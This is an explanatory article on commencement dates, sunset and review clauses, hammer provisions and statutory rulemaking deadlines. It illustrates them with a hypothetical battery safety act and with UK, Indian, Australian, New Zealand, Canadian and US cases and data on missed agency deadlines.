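# Sunset clauses and commencement deadlines in technology and safety law

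## What are start dates, sunset clauses and review clauses for?

Legislatures use start dates, sunset clauses and review clauses to control the timing of laws. A start date fixes when a law takes legal effect. A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a minister or regulator to evaluate the law by a set date, but the law continues whatever the evaluation finds. Many statutes also set deadlines for officials to write the detailed rules. Legal scholars call all of these provisions "timing rules".

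Start dates, sunset clauses and review clauses matter because a vote in a legislature changes little by itself. Before the first inspection, a minister has to bring the law into force, a regulator has to fill in its details and firms have to change what they do, and any of them may prefer to wait. Legislatures also worry that a law will outlive its purpose because nobody gets round to repealing it.

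### The life of a safety law

Suppose that wall-mounted home batteries, which store solar power for the night, have started several house fires, and a parliament passes a Home Battery Safety Act. The Act bans the sale of any battery that fails a fire test. A new regulator must write the test, approve each new model before it goes on sale, and inspect the makers. The minister must publish a review in the fifth year after enactment, and the whole Act expires in the eighth year unless parliament renews it.

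A bill can become an Act without any of it coming into force. Erskine May's *Commencement*, an entry in the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, says that an Act with no stated start date takes effect on Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. In New Zealand, such an Act starts the day after Royal Assent, according to the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which issues guidelines on drafting laws there. Often the Act does state how its start date is set. Canadian statutes "quite frequently" start on a day that the cabinet fixes by order, according to Government of Canada drafting guidance.

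Commencement is when an enacted provision takes legal effect, and a commencement power lets a minister choose the date. Parts of one Act can start at different times. The explanatory notes to a British Act of 2007 list, under the heading *Commencement Date*, some provisions that start on the day the Act is passed, others that start two months later, and the rest, which start when a minister makes an order. If the battery Act follows this pattern, the regulator exists from the first day, but the ban on sales doesn't start until the minister signs an order. This gives the government its first chance to stall, because it can delay the ban by not signing and nobody has to announce the delay.

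Drafters often want the rule-making powers to start before the duties, so that the rules are ready in time. New Zealand's Legislation Act 2019 did this by starting its regulation-making section ahead of the rest. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australian federal bills, describes a general provision that lets officials make rules and appointments as soon as an Act has received assent, though these have no effect until the Act commences.

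The second opportunity for delay comes when the regulator writes the rules. The battery ban refers to a fire test that the regulator will prescribe. Until it does, the ban applies to nobody, even if it is fully in force. Legislatures leave such gaps on purpose. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, observe that Congress rarely sets the content of an agency's decisions, because tight instructions would lose the benefit of the agency's discretion and expertise. Congress can still control the agency's procedure and timing. It controls timing through statutory deadlines, which are dates by which a law orders a regulator or minister to act.

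Suppose the regulator does publish its test and gives makers eighteen months to redesign their products. Firms must obey the duty from the end of that period, called the compliance date. EU regulations similarly "enter into force" and, often much later, "apply". The third opening is that somebody can move the compliance date. The fourth comes after that date, when inspectors should be buying batteries and fire-testing them, but a regulator with two inspectors for the whole country will not test many.

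If the minister starts the ban in the fourth year, the review in the fifth will have at most one year of evidence, and the ban will have only half of its eight years left to run. Drafters can avoid this by counting both periods from commencement, but then a minister who never starts the law never has to review it. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, finds that some of their effects persist after expiry because the laws also change behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. For example, a maker that has already retooled for safer cells may well keep making them.

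### Four kinds of executive delay

Executive delay is a government's failure to start, implement or enforce a law the legislature has passed. In the battery example it can take four forms, each of which can happen for legitimate reasons: the minister does not bring the ban into force, the regulator does not write the test, someone postpones the compliance date, or nobody enforces the ban once it applies.

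A minister may hold back commencement because no laboratory can yet run the test, the approvals database does not work, or the finance ministry has not paid for the inspectors. Starting the ban anyway would stop the sale of safe batteries along with the dangerous ones. The reasons may also be political, such as a change of government or a minister who no longer wants the ban. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee warns that a commencement power risks "the will of Parliament being thwarted" by an executive that no longer supports the Act. In 1997 a peer asked British ministers about 69 Acts with provisions not yet in force (Hansard, 1997).

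Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) describes both good and bad reasons for agencies to issue rules late. American agencies must usually publish a proposal, take comments from the public and experts, answer them where necessary, and weigh conflicting interests, all with limited staff and other duties. Wu thinks many cases of "agency delay" are agencies taking the time the job needs. But an agency may also be incompetent or influenced by special interests, and one run by a new administration may dislike a law that the previous one signed. Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later* reports a similar list of good reasons from the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, including lack of information and worry about the economy. Worry about the economy is hard to police as a reason for delay, because almost any rule costs somebody money.

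Postponement differs in that a date already exists and firms have planned around it. If the fire test turns out to pass batteries that later burn, moving the date is plainly right. Fagan and Khan summarise an economic model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that money spent on making it is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small. House fires fit the last condition badly, because a ban has benefits as soon as it prevents a fire. The political case for postponing usually comes from firms that are behind. Postponing puts firms that redesigned on time at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to be late next time.

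Non-enforcement is the least visible of the four. A regulator short of inspectors has to choose targets, and a lenient first year can help honest firms learn the rules. But a government that dislikes the law can also prevent enforcement by cutting the inspection budget, without withholding a commencement order or postponing a date, so the law still appears to be fully in force. Timing rules help least here, because a start date can bring a duty into force but doesn't provide inspectors to check compliance. A review clause might reveal the problem if the legislature has asked for a count of inspections.

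Legislatures have trouble telling good delay from bad, because a minister waiting for a laboratory and a minister waiting for the next election will both say that preparations continue. Lawmakers write the Act years earlier and cannot know which kind of minister they will face, so they decide in advance what will happen during a delay.

### Who has to act

Every device described here sets a default, which is what happens under the law if nobody acts by the date. Anyone who wants a different result must act to get it.

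In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) argue that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content. Timing decides when the costs and benefits arrive, and therefore which private groups, citizens and officials gain. Legislatures use timing rules to reduce agency problems, and Gersen and Posner think they should. These problems arise when one party acts for another but has interests of its own, as when legislators act for the public, or ministers and regulators act for the legislature.

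Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, values a law that yields a benefit *v* every year, with each year's benefit counting for a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ), or 20 times the annual benefit if δ is 0.95. The first five years account for about 4.5 of that 20, or 23%. A law that lasts five years therefore delivers 23% of the permanent law's value, and a permanent law that starts five years late loses the same share. A battery maker that would rather not comply can use the same calculation to estimate how much a five-year delay would save it in compliance costs.

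Gersen treats this as the simple case because it leaves out the chance that a later legislature will repeal the permanent law or extend the temporary one. Once those chances are included, the effort of legislating matters. Every law has enactment costs, the work of getting it passed, and maintenance costs, the later work of fending off attempts to repeal or amend it. A temporary law incurs enactment costs again at each renewal but may need less defending in between. Gersen finds no theoretical or empirical support for the common belief that temporary laws take legislators more work overall. They do shift the work to a later date, and often to other people.

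The first US Congress debated whether its tariff law, the Impost Act, should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a future Congress could always repeal the Act. Elbridge Gerry answered that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. An expiry date means that people who want to keep the tariff, rather than those who want to end it, must get a bill through both houses and past the president's veto. Congress adopted James Madison's proposal to include one. Gersen concludes more generally that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the executive.

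Start dates work in the same way. Under a bare commencement power, a minister can keep battery rules from starting by doing nothing. If the Act includes a backstop date, the rules start automatically on that date unless someone has started them sooner. New Zealand's Land Transfer Act 2017 had a backstop 18 months after assent, and the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee generally recommends one wherever ministers control the start date. Australian drafters are stricter. OPC usually allows six months and rarely more than twelve, after which the law normally starts automatically.

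A hammer provision is like a commencement backstop, but it applies to a regulator's deadline for making rules. If the regulator misses the deadline, a set consequence takes effect, usually a strict rule, and Wu stresses that nobody has to sue to make this happen. In 1984 Congress provided that the land disposal of certain hazardous wastes would become illegal unless the Environmental Protection Agency decided within 32 months that a ban was unnecessary, which gave the waste industry a strong reason to help the agency finish. A 1990 food-labelling law had a milder hammer. If the regulator did not finish its rules within 24 months, its own proposals would become binding, so a food company that was content with the proposed labels had no reason to help.

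Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that defaults also change how industry behaves in court, using two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would take effect automatically unless a new consumer agency issued rules within 18 months of opening. Any such rules had to take effect within a year of issue, which prevented endless extensions. Lenders supplied data, the agency adjusted its rules, and no lawsuits followed. For debit-card fees, Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep them "reasonable and proportional" to cost but set no default figure, so fees would be effectively unregulated again if a court struck the rule down. The Federal Reserve first proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage, perhaps, Lipton suggests, because it feared the banks would sue.

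This comparison covers two cases, chosen by a writer who favours hammers, and the second fits imperfectly because the first lawsuit over the fee cap came from merchants who wanted it lower. The basic logic still seems sound, since a firm has little to lose by attacking a rule if the alternative is no rule. Lipton warns that future statutes on artificial intelligence or privacy may come close to no regulation at all if they leave the hard choices to agencies without a hammer.

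Under deemed approval, the law treats an individual application as approved by default if the regulator does not decide in time. If the battery regulator has 90 days to assess a new model and spends them on other work, the model can go on sale.

| Device | If nobody acts | Whom that favours | Who must act for a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commencement power | The provision stays on paper | Opponents of the law, and ministers who would rather not pay for it | The minister |
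| Backstop date | The provision starts on the date | Supporters of the law | Anyone who wants delay, through a new law |
| Statutory deadline | No rules appear, and the regulator is in breach | Firms that the rules would bind | The regulator, or someone with the right to sue |
| Hammer provision | The set consequence takes effect | Usually supporters of strict rules, though it depends on the consequence | The regulator, by finishing its rules |
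| Sunset clause | The law, power or body expires | Opponents of the law | Supporters, by winning a new vote |
| Review clause | The law continues, with or without a review | Supporters of the law as it stands | Critics, by winning repeal or amendment |
| Deemed approval | The product gets its approval | The applicant | The regulator, by refusing in time |

The table assumes that the people in its last column are able to act, and this is the point about sunset clauses that people doubt most. In an exchange that Reason published, a Professor Pierce argued that Congress lacks the capacity to reconsider the broad powers it has given to agencies. He thought that if those powers had expiry dates, they would in most circumstances lapse with nothing to replace them, including those on air quality. Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*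 reports that most of the temporary laws it examined from the Israeli parliament eventually expired.

A fixed date binds ministers and regulators but not the legislature that wrote it, which can change the date by passing another law, just as it can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. This may not be difficult where the government has a majority in parliament, as it usually does in Britain. In the United States, both houses of Congress and normally the president would have to agree. Even with a majority, a minister who cannot meet a backstop date would have to introduce a bill and defend it in public, while a minister who can choose the start date without a deadline can delay it without a bill.

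Legislators sometimes delay a law's start to win votes for it. Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal argue that some reforms cannot pass if they take effect immediately but can pass if they take effect later, an argument Fagan takes up in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*. They call such provisions sunrise rules. The delay also gives the law's opponents several years to win an election and move the date again.

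## Can ministers leave a law unimplemented?

Ministers in Britain can usually leave a law unimplemented for as long as Parliament tolerates it. Many Acts let a minister choose the start date without setting a deadline. The courts have held that a minister may not permanently give up the power to choose, but they won't choose the date themselves.

### Inside a commencement clause

The *Sentencing Act 2026* changes how much of a sentence prisoners in England and Wales serve in custody, and section 49 lets the Secretary of State decide when parts of it start. Some provisions started on the day the Act passed, including every power to make regulations, so officials could begin drafting at once. Thirteen sections and two schedules started two months later. Everything else starts "on such day as the Secretary of State may by regulations appoint", with no deadline, and the minister may appoint different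 days "for different purposes or areas".

A minister uses the power to bring a law into force by signing a statutory instrument, the usual form of British secondary legislation. *The Sentencing Act 2026 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations 2026*, signed on 13 April, was the third commencement instrument under that Act. Parliament does not scrutinise commencement instruments, as the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, points out in *Prisoner release*. That makes sense if the instrument only sets the date for a policy Parliament has already approved.

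Legislators rarely examine commencement clauses closely. Lord Norton of Louth, a Conservative peer and professor of government who has pursued the subject for more than two decades, told the Lords in a 2013 debate (Hansard) that members see the headings at the back of a bill, assume the provisions are standard and think their work is done. In the same debate, the Labour peer Baroness Royall repeated a remark overheard in the Commons that a section the Lords had added by amendment didn't really matter because the government wouldn't implement it anyway. The story is third-hand, but any government could accept an unwelcome amendment to get a bill through and then never bring the amendment into force.

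### How much law never starts

The House of Lords Library estimated in 2022 that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020, about eight a year, contained at least one provision that had never come fully into force, according to the Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026).

Earlier governments had only a rough idea of how many Acts were not fully in force. Asked for a list in Hansard (1977), the minister Michael Foot replied that nobody kept a central record and that compiling one would cost too much. The Lord Chancellor gave much the same answer in Hansard (1993), but added that he believed about 120 Acts passed since 1920 were not fully implemented. In 2010 another peer obtained a list for Acts passed since 1997, and Norton counted 147 on it. One had no provisions in force, and another had 45 sections and seven schedules wholly or partly unimplemented.

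These figures do not establish a rising trend, because they cover different periods and the 2010 list must include recent Acts that ministers were still preparing to start. An Act also drops off such lists when Parliament repeals its dormant sections. All the figures count Acts, so an Act with one forgotten subsection counts the same as an Act whose whole scheme was abandoned. Lord Gardiner, answering Norton for the government in 2013, said that only a very small proportion of legislation remained uncommenced after two or three years. He gave no number, but he and the Library could both be right, since an Act may have hundreds of provisions and still be counted when only a few are uncommenced.

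### Care costs, pornography and prisons

A few dormant provisions are central to their Acts. In England, people with savings above a threshold pay for their own social care, and those with long illnesses such as dementia can pay very large sums. Section 15 of the Care Act 2014 sets a lifetime cap on these costs, beyond which the council may not charge. Ministers planned to start it in April 2016 at £72,000. In 2015 they postponed it to 2020, after councils asked them to spend the money on existing services. In 2017 they dropped the 2020 date. Boris Johnson's government revived the cap in 2021 at £86,000, to start in October 2023. Rishi Sunak's government delayed it to October 2025, and in July 2024 the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cancelled it. Section 15 is still on the statute book, and the Hansard Society notes that a minister who wanted the cap might be able to start it without a new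 Act.

Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 ran into trouble partly for administrative reasons. It required commercial pornography sites to check that visitors in the United Kingdom were adults, and a regulator could have internet providers block sites that refused. The government missed its first target of April 2018 and then announced a start on 15 July 2019. Less than a month before that date, the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told MPs that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the standards for the checks, as EU law required. That October his successor, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not start Part 3 and would pursue its aim through a wider law on online harms.

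Ministers had a case for abandoning Part 3. It did not cover pornography on social media, and privacy campaigners feared that age-check firms would collect records of who watched what. But the wider law, the Online Safety Act, did not pass until 2023, and its duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, six years after the abandoned start date for Part 3. Parliament did not repeal Part 3 until the 2023 Act, long after ministers had decided against implementing it.

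Ministers paused early releases under the Sentencing Act after they had fixed a start date. The Act would release most prisoners on fixed-term sentences after a third of the term, instead of 40% or half, and some more serious offenders after half instead of two thirds. On 8 June 2026 the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, signed the order to start this on 2 September. Andy Burnham then became prime minister, and on 23 July he paused the plan and promised that nobody would leave prison under it before an urgent review (Bicer, 2026, *British premier pauses prisoner early release plan, orders urgent review*).

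The review led to two rounds of changes, according to the Prison Reform Trust's guide for prisoners, *The Sentencing Act 2026* (2026). On 4 August the government moved the start to 1 October and excluded people serving sentences for rape, serious child sex offences and grooming. On 30 August it also excluded manslaughter, death by drunk or dangerous driving, and historic child sex offences. The new rules now apply in ten stages by length of sentence, from 1 October 2026 to 8 June 2027. Neilson's *Early release and the progression model* cites a Ministry of Justice estimate that 4,500 current prisoners will leave early over the ten stages and that 1,400 are no longer eligible because of the exclusions. By the third stage, in November, LBC's *Hundreds more prisoners due to leave jail in latest phase* put the total at about 5,000, down from 6,000.

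The pause delayed the new rules by four weeks. The exclusions are more serious constitutionally, because Parliament had debated the release of violent and sexual offenders at length before it passed the Act. Ministers then started the new rules for some prisoners and not others, through an instrument that Parliament doesn't scrutinise. In effect, they used their power to choose the start date to change the policy for about 1,400 people. The Hansard Society asks the government to clarify whether the exclusions are temporary and, if they are permanent, whether ministers should need Parliament's approval. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026), Burnham said he had wanted to exclude more offenders but could not without risking the collapse of the prison system within months, so prison capacity limited him more than the wording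 of the Act did.

Even a short delay can disrupt the parts of a reform that have already started. The prison service kept to its plan to stop releasing adults early on an electronic tag from 2 September, even though the scheme replacing that arrangement had slipped to October. The Prison Reform Trust warned that some prisoners might leave later than they had expected. Its chief executive, Pia Sinha, quoted by Hewson (2026) in *PRT comment*, called the exclusions politically understandable but said they had disrupted careful planning and reduced the number of prison places the Act would free. In *Early release October delay must be used to deliver safeguards for victims* (2026), the Victims' Commissioner, Claire Waxman, welcomed the extra month, provided that agencies used it to improve protection for victims.

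### The Fire Brigades Union case

The leading British case on commencement powers is *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Fire Brigades Union*, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in April 1995.

From 1964 the government compensated victims of violent crime without an Act, using the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that do not come from Parliament. Assessors calculated each payment much as a civil court calculates damages, with an allowance for lost earnings. Sections 108 to 117 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 put this scheme into law, and section 171 let the Home Secretary choose the start date. Five years later, no Home Secretary had brought those sections into force. At the end of 1993 the government announced a cheaper scheme, again under the prerogative, which would pay a fixed sum for each type of injury from April 1994. In its white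 paper, it said ministers would not implement the 1988 sections and would ask Parliament to repeal them when an opportunity arose. The Fire Brigades Union and other unions, whose members risked violence at work, challenged the decision in court.

The unions argued that the Home Secretary had a duty to bring the 1988 sections into force, but they lost on this point. Parliament had set no date, and Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech for the majority, thought that a court ordering commencement would be interfering in the legislative process.

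They also argued that the Home Secretary had abused his powers by bringing in a rival scheme, and won this point by three to two. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that Parliament gives a minister a commencement power so that the provisions will start when the time is right. The word "may" therefore does not leave the minister free to decide never to start the law. He must keep commencement under consideration, and cannot give up the power for himself or his successors. The Home Secretary had in effect given it up, because once he had set up a scheme at odds with the one in the Act, he could no longer consider with an open mind whether to start the statutory one. Lord Lloyd and Lord Nicholls agreed that the new scheme was unlawful, and Lord Lloyd distinguished between delaying a provision and abandoning it.

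Lord Keith and Lord Mustill dissented. Lord Keith held that the Home Secretary answered to Parliament, not the courts, for his use of the power. Lord Mustill did not think the Home Secretary had made the statutory scheme impossible to implement, since ministers could still change course. He also worried about judges stepping in whenever Parliament's supervision of ministers seemed weak.

The unions' victory did not bring the 1988 sections into force. Parliament repealed them in the Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995, which authorised a scheme of fixed payments. Ministers got most of what they had wanted, but they had to win a parliamentary vote, which they had tried to avoid through the white paper.

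A minister can probably meet the duty to keep commencement under consideration by saying every year that the matter remains under review, however long the review goes on. The judgment therefore mainly affects ministers who announce that they will never bring a law into force. Morgan's 2019 statement looks very similar to the 1993 white paper in this respect. The exclusions from the Sentencing Act would too if the government declared them permanent, although the Fire Brigades Union case depended on a rival scheme and a court might treat a bare refusal differently.

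India's Supreme Court had faced a similar question thirteen years earlier in *A.K. Roy v Union of India*, a case about preventive detention, which means locking people up without trial for what they might do. Indira Gandhi's government had jailed its opponents during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. The next parliament passed the Forty-fourth Amendment to the constitution, and section 3 tightened the rules on preventive detention. It cut the time the state could hold someone without review by an advisory board from three months to two, and gave High Court chief justices a say in who sat on the boards. The government could choose the start date of each provision. It started most of the amendment in 1979 but left out section 3. Gandhi returned to power in 1980, and her government detained Roy, an opposition member of parliament.

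Three of the five judges refused to order the government to bring section 3 into force. They held that Parliament had left the timing to the government and could censure ministers if it felt betrayed. Justices Gupta and Tulzapurkar dissented on this point because they did not think a power to choose a date allowed the government to postpone the amendment indefinitely. Section 3 was still not in force four decades later.

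The Indian court later took a middle course in *Aeltemesh Rein v Union of India* (1988), ordering the government to consider within six months whether to start a section of the Advocates Act 1961 that had been dormant for 27 years. The British duty is similar but has no deadline. Even with this order, the government did not start the section until 2011, 23 years later.

### Automatic start: Australia and New Zealand

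If courts will not order commencement, the legislature has to write the remedy into the Act by making the provision either start automatically or lapse after a set period.

One objection to starting a law automatically is that the date may arrive before the rules are ready. How much this matters depends on how the duty is written. The home battery ban would have no effect until somebody wrote the test. If an Act requires makers to take reasonable steps to prevent fires, they can start work without detailed rules, though they will complain that they don't know how much is enough. Approval schemes are the hardest to start automatically, because if an Act bans the sale of any battery without the regulator's approval and the regulator cannot yet grant approvals, all sales must stop.

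Australian federal Acts often started by proclamation, a formal order that the Governor-General makes on ministers' advice. Australia moved to automatic commencement after long complaints about this practice. The Parliament of Australia's *Legislation by proclamation* quotes a committee that called the number of Acts awaiting proclamation a "complete derogation of responsibility by departments and Ministers". One department hoped to have an Act protecting cultural heritage proclaimed towards the end of 1987, two years after its introduction. The committee also complained that the government had pushed another bill through as urgent on the last sitting day of 1985.

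The standard commencement clause in Australian federal Acts still lets the Governor-General fix the start date by proclamation, but the law now starts automatically if no date is fixed within six months. The Senate's standing orders require the government to table a list of unproclaimed provisions each year, with reasons and a timetable.

Six months is a short time to write technical rules, but Australia's general provision lets officials make rules before commencement, and drafters can ask for a longer period if the work needs it. Where a law depends on something outside the government's control, such as a treaty coming into force, drafters usually tie the start to that event and provide that the law does not start at all without it. If a department still fails to finish the rules in time, the law starts without them, and the damage depends on the kind of duty the law contains.

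New Zealand relies on guidance that Parliament can ignore. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Some specific types of empowering provisions* asks departments to justify any power to choose the start date, and to have a realistic timetable for using it. The committee's concern is practical as well as constitutional, because a build-up of laws not yet in force makes the statute book harder to read and less certain. Under the backstop date it recommends, an Act starts automatically if ministers do not act, as in Australia, but each Act can have its own period, which meets the objection better than a uniform six months would. The government brought the Land Transfer Act 2017 into force on 12 November 2018, about two months before its backstop.

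A start date written into an Act prevents ministers from simply leaving the law unstarted, but a new majority can still repeal it. In 2022 New Zealand's parliament passed amendments that would have cut the nicotine in cigarettes, reduced the number of shops selling them and banned sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. Each measure had a start date between 2024 and 2027. A coalition that opposed the measures came to power in late 2023 and had to pass an Act to repeal them, which it did in February 2024. Because of the start dates, parliament had to vote on abandoning the measures, and the public knew straight away that they were gone.

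Such dates would have changed the British cases, though not always for the better. With a twelve-month backstop in the Sentencing Act, the new release rules would have applied to everybody from January 2027, including the 1,400 excluded prisoners, unless Parliament amended the Act. But the five stages planned for February to June 2027 would also have started at once, which the staging was meant to prevent. An eighteen-month backstop would have left time for the stages. For the pornography checks, a backstop in July 2019 would have started a duty whose standards the government had not notified to the European Commission, and EU law generally lets firms ignore technical rules that a state has failed to notify. The government would have had to correct its mistake quickly or defend a law that it could not enforce.

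### Automatic repeal: Canada and Lord Norton

Under Canada's Statutes Repeal Act, passed in 2008 and effective from 2010, a law that ministers leave unimplemented is repealed by default after about ten years. Each year the justice minister must give both houses of Parliament a list of the Acts and provisions that need a cabinet order to take effect, received assent at least nine years before the end of the previous year, and are not yet in force. Everything on the list is repealed on 31 December of that year unless the government brings it into force first or either house resolves to keep it.

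The objection about missing rules does not apply to this device, since nothing starts automatically. But the device does little to prevent delay, because a minister who dislikes a provision can let the ten-year period run out without asking anyone to repeal it. The annual list gives opponents of the repeal a warning and a vote, and the Senate regularly passes a resolution, at the government's request, to save some provisions from repeal. These regularly include the law implementing the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not come into force. The device mostly clears out unused provisions, and ten years is far too long a deadline to put pressure on a government over a safety law.

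Norton's first proposal was similar but set a shorter period. In 2000, a commission he chaired for the Conservative Party recommended that any section not in force within five years of Royal Assent should cease to have effect. It took the idea from a bill Viscount Cranborne had introduced in 1999. According to Hansard, Norton expected the proposal to have a "salutary effect on Ministers". Lord Brooke, who had served on the commission, compared it to planning permission, which encourages people to build because it lapses after a time. Lord Cormack wanted to go further and remove any law not in force by the end of the parliament that passed it.

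Lord Gardiner replied that a fixed period would be arbitrary, and that Parliament might lose a good law because officials had failed to settle the details in time. Cormack's version would make it very hard for governments to legislate late in a parliament, which he said was very good.

Brooke's comparison with planning permission fails because the holder of a permission wants to build. A minister who has inherited a law from the other party may be happy to see it lapse, and the five-year rule would let him repeal it by waiting. Under the rule, section 15 of the Care Act would have lapsed in May 2019, two years before Johnson's government revived the cap on care costs. The rule does put pressure on a government that supports its own law but keeps giving priority to other work.

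A sunset clause also suits laws that Parliament passes as a threat. The Electronic Communications Act 2000 contained a regulatory scheme for use if the industry failed to regulate itself, and the scheme would lapse after five years if nobody needed it. Gardiner said that self-regulation had worked and the scheme had lapsed, and he thought this was a good use of a sunset clause. Firms knew what would happen if they behaved badly and when the threat would end.

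Norton has since proposed three changes, according to the Hansard Society. He would move the commencement clause from the end of a bill to the beginning, so that members notice it. Ministers would have to report regularly on provisions not yet in force and explain long delays. The commencement clause would also set a deadline for ministers to bring provisions into force.

The first two options leave the default as it is, so a minister can still do nothing, and neither can start a law before its rules exist. Some reporting already happens. Gardiner told the Lords that departments publish an assessment of every Act three to five years after enactment, with an explanation for anything uncommenced. A yearly report would show earlier that a law had stalled. With a time limit, Parliament would have to say whether the provision starts or lapses when the limit expires. If only the minister's power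 ended, the provision would stay in the statute book but could not start without a new Act. For a safety law, a start is the better choice, with a period long enough to write the rules and an early start for the power to write them. A lapse makes more sense for reserve powers and for laws that wait on an outside event.

Nobody appears to have counted dormant provisions before and after one of these reforms. Britain has several counts but has not adopted a general reform. Canada's annual lists began with its Act, so they don't show how much dormant law existed before it, and they can shrink because provisions are repealed rather than brought into force. The Australian Senate's lists could support a better test, comparing the share of provisions not yet in force two years after assent under old and new commencement clauses. Until then, the case for automatic commencement rests on its legal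 effect alone.

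## Do regulators meet statutory deadlines for writing rules?

American regulators miss more than half of the deadlines that Congress sets for writing rules. A missed deadline may still speed up a rule, because a rule that comes a year late might have taken even longer without a deadline. Researchers have found it much easier to count missed deadlines than to work out how much time deadlines save.

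### How Congress sets a deadline

Most American safety statutes, like the home battery ban, do little until an agency writes the detailed rules. Atherley's 2015 study for the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, gives the example of hexavalent chromium, an industrial compound that is dangerous to inhale. In July 1993 a trade union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, to tighten the exposure limit at once. OSHA declined to issue an emergency limit but agreed to start work on a rule. The petitioners sued over the delay in 1997 and lost, then sued again in 2002 and won. OSHA issued the rule in 2006.

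Those challenging OSHA's delay had to persuade a court that it was unreasonable, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, requires only that an agency act "within a reasonable time". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, Congress can go further by enacting either a nonbinding time frame or a hard deadline.

A hard deadline may apply to the proposed rule, which the agency publishes for comment, or to the final rule, which binds firms. A deadline for the final rule is far more demanding, because agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to finalise a rule after proposing it, and a complicated proposal may itself take years to prepare. Most deadlines come from a new Act that orders a particular rule. Others recur, as with the Energy Department's duty to review its efficiency standards, or begin when somebody files a petition,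 for example to have a species protected. Congress sometimes sets many deadlines at once. The 1984 hazardous-waste law, which contained the hammer provision on land disposal, also gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos, 2023).

### How many deadlines agencies meet

Atherley used the Unified Agenda, a catalogue of planned and finished rules that the White House budget office compiles from agencies' own reports. He found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, spread over 58 agencies, and had enough information to check 2,684 of them. He counted a deadline as met if the agency took the required step on or before the due date. Agencies met 47.4% of those he checked and missed about 1,410. The study's conclusion gives the number missed as "nearly 1,300", which doesn't match its own table. For deadlines that came straight from a new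 Act, the rate was 46%.

His assumptions favored the agencies. Where the record named only a month, he assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. He counted temporary rules as final ones, and tried to leave out delays that Congress had approved or a lawsuit had caused. But he had to drop more than 1,600 deadlines, many because the records were incomplete. If agencies keep worse records of the rules they neglect, the true rate is lower than 47%.

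The share of deadlines that agencies meet varies a lot from year to year. They met more than 70% of 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35% of 180 in 2011. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from the Dodd-Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act (the health insurance reform), which together ordered hundreds of complex rules on short timetables. A separate count for 2011 by Public Citizen, which Atherley cites, found that agencies missed 78% of the deadlines on 159 rules. The rate also differs between agencies. Over the whole period, the EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines and the Interior Department 63%, while the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met between 39% and 41%.

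A count like this treats a rule that is one day late the same as a rule that never appears. Some delays are very long. Sylvester (2024) mentions a court case about lead in household dust, in which the EPA had delayed for over eight years after the American Academy of Pediatrics called the agency's standards obsolete.

Agencies meet deadlines much more often when a court sets them. Atherley counted just under 600 court-set deadlines in the same period, and agencies met nearly 80% of them. After the chromium petitioners won in 2002, they settled on a timetable with OSHA that required a proposed rule by October 2004 and a final rule by late February 2006, and OSHA met both dates.

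The gap between the 47% of statutory deadlines met and the 80% of court-set deadlines met probably exaggerates the effect of a court order. More than 500 of the court-set deadlines fell on the EPA and the Interior Department, which were also the best of the big agencies at meeting statutory deadlines. The EPA met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines and nearly 90% of its court-set ones. Interior met 63% of its statutory deadlines, and its Fish and Wildlife Service met about 81% of its court-set ones. The gap within these departments is 18 to 25 points, smaller than the overall gap. Congress also sets its deadlines before work on a rule starts, whereas judges set theirs later, when the agency may already have done much of the work. Sometimes the agency has helped negotiate the court's date.

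Even a gap of 18 points is large, and the most likely reason for it is that officials fear a judge more than they fear Congress. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration seemed to be an exception, since it met only 46% of its 26 court-set deadlines.

### What a deadline changes

Atherley's figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show how long the same rules would have taken without deadlines. Other researchers have compared rules or statutes with and without deadlines.

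In *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016), Yackee and Yackee examined how often Acts granting new rule-making power led to any rule at all. They identified 390 Acts passed between 1947 and 1987 that gave such power to the Interior Department, whose work ranges from national parks to mining. They then searched for final rules that cited each Act and had been proposed by 1990. Only 41% of the Acts had produced a rule. The share was almost the same, 42%, among Acts passed by 1980, which gave the department at least ten years to write one.

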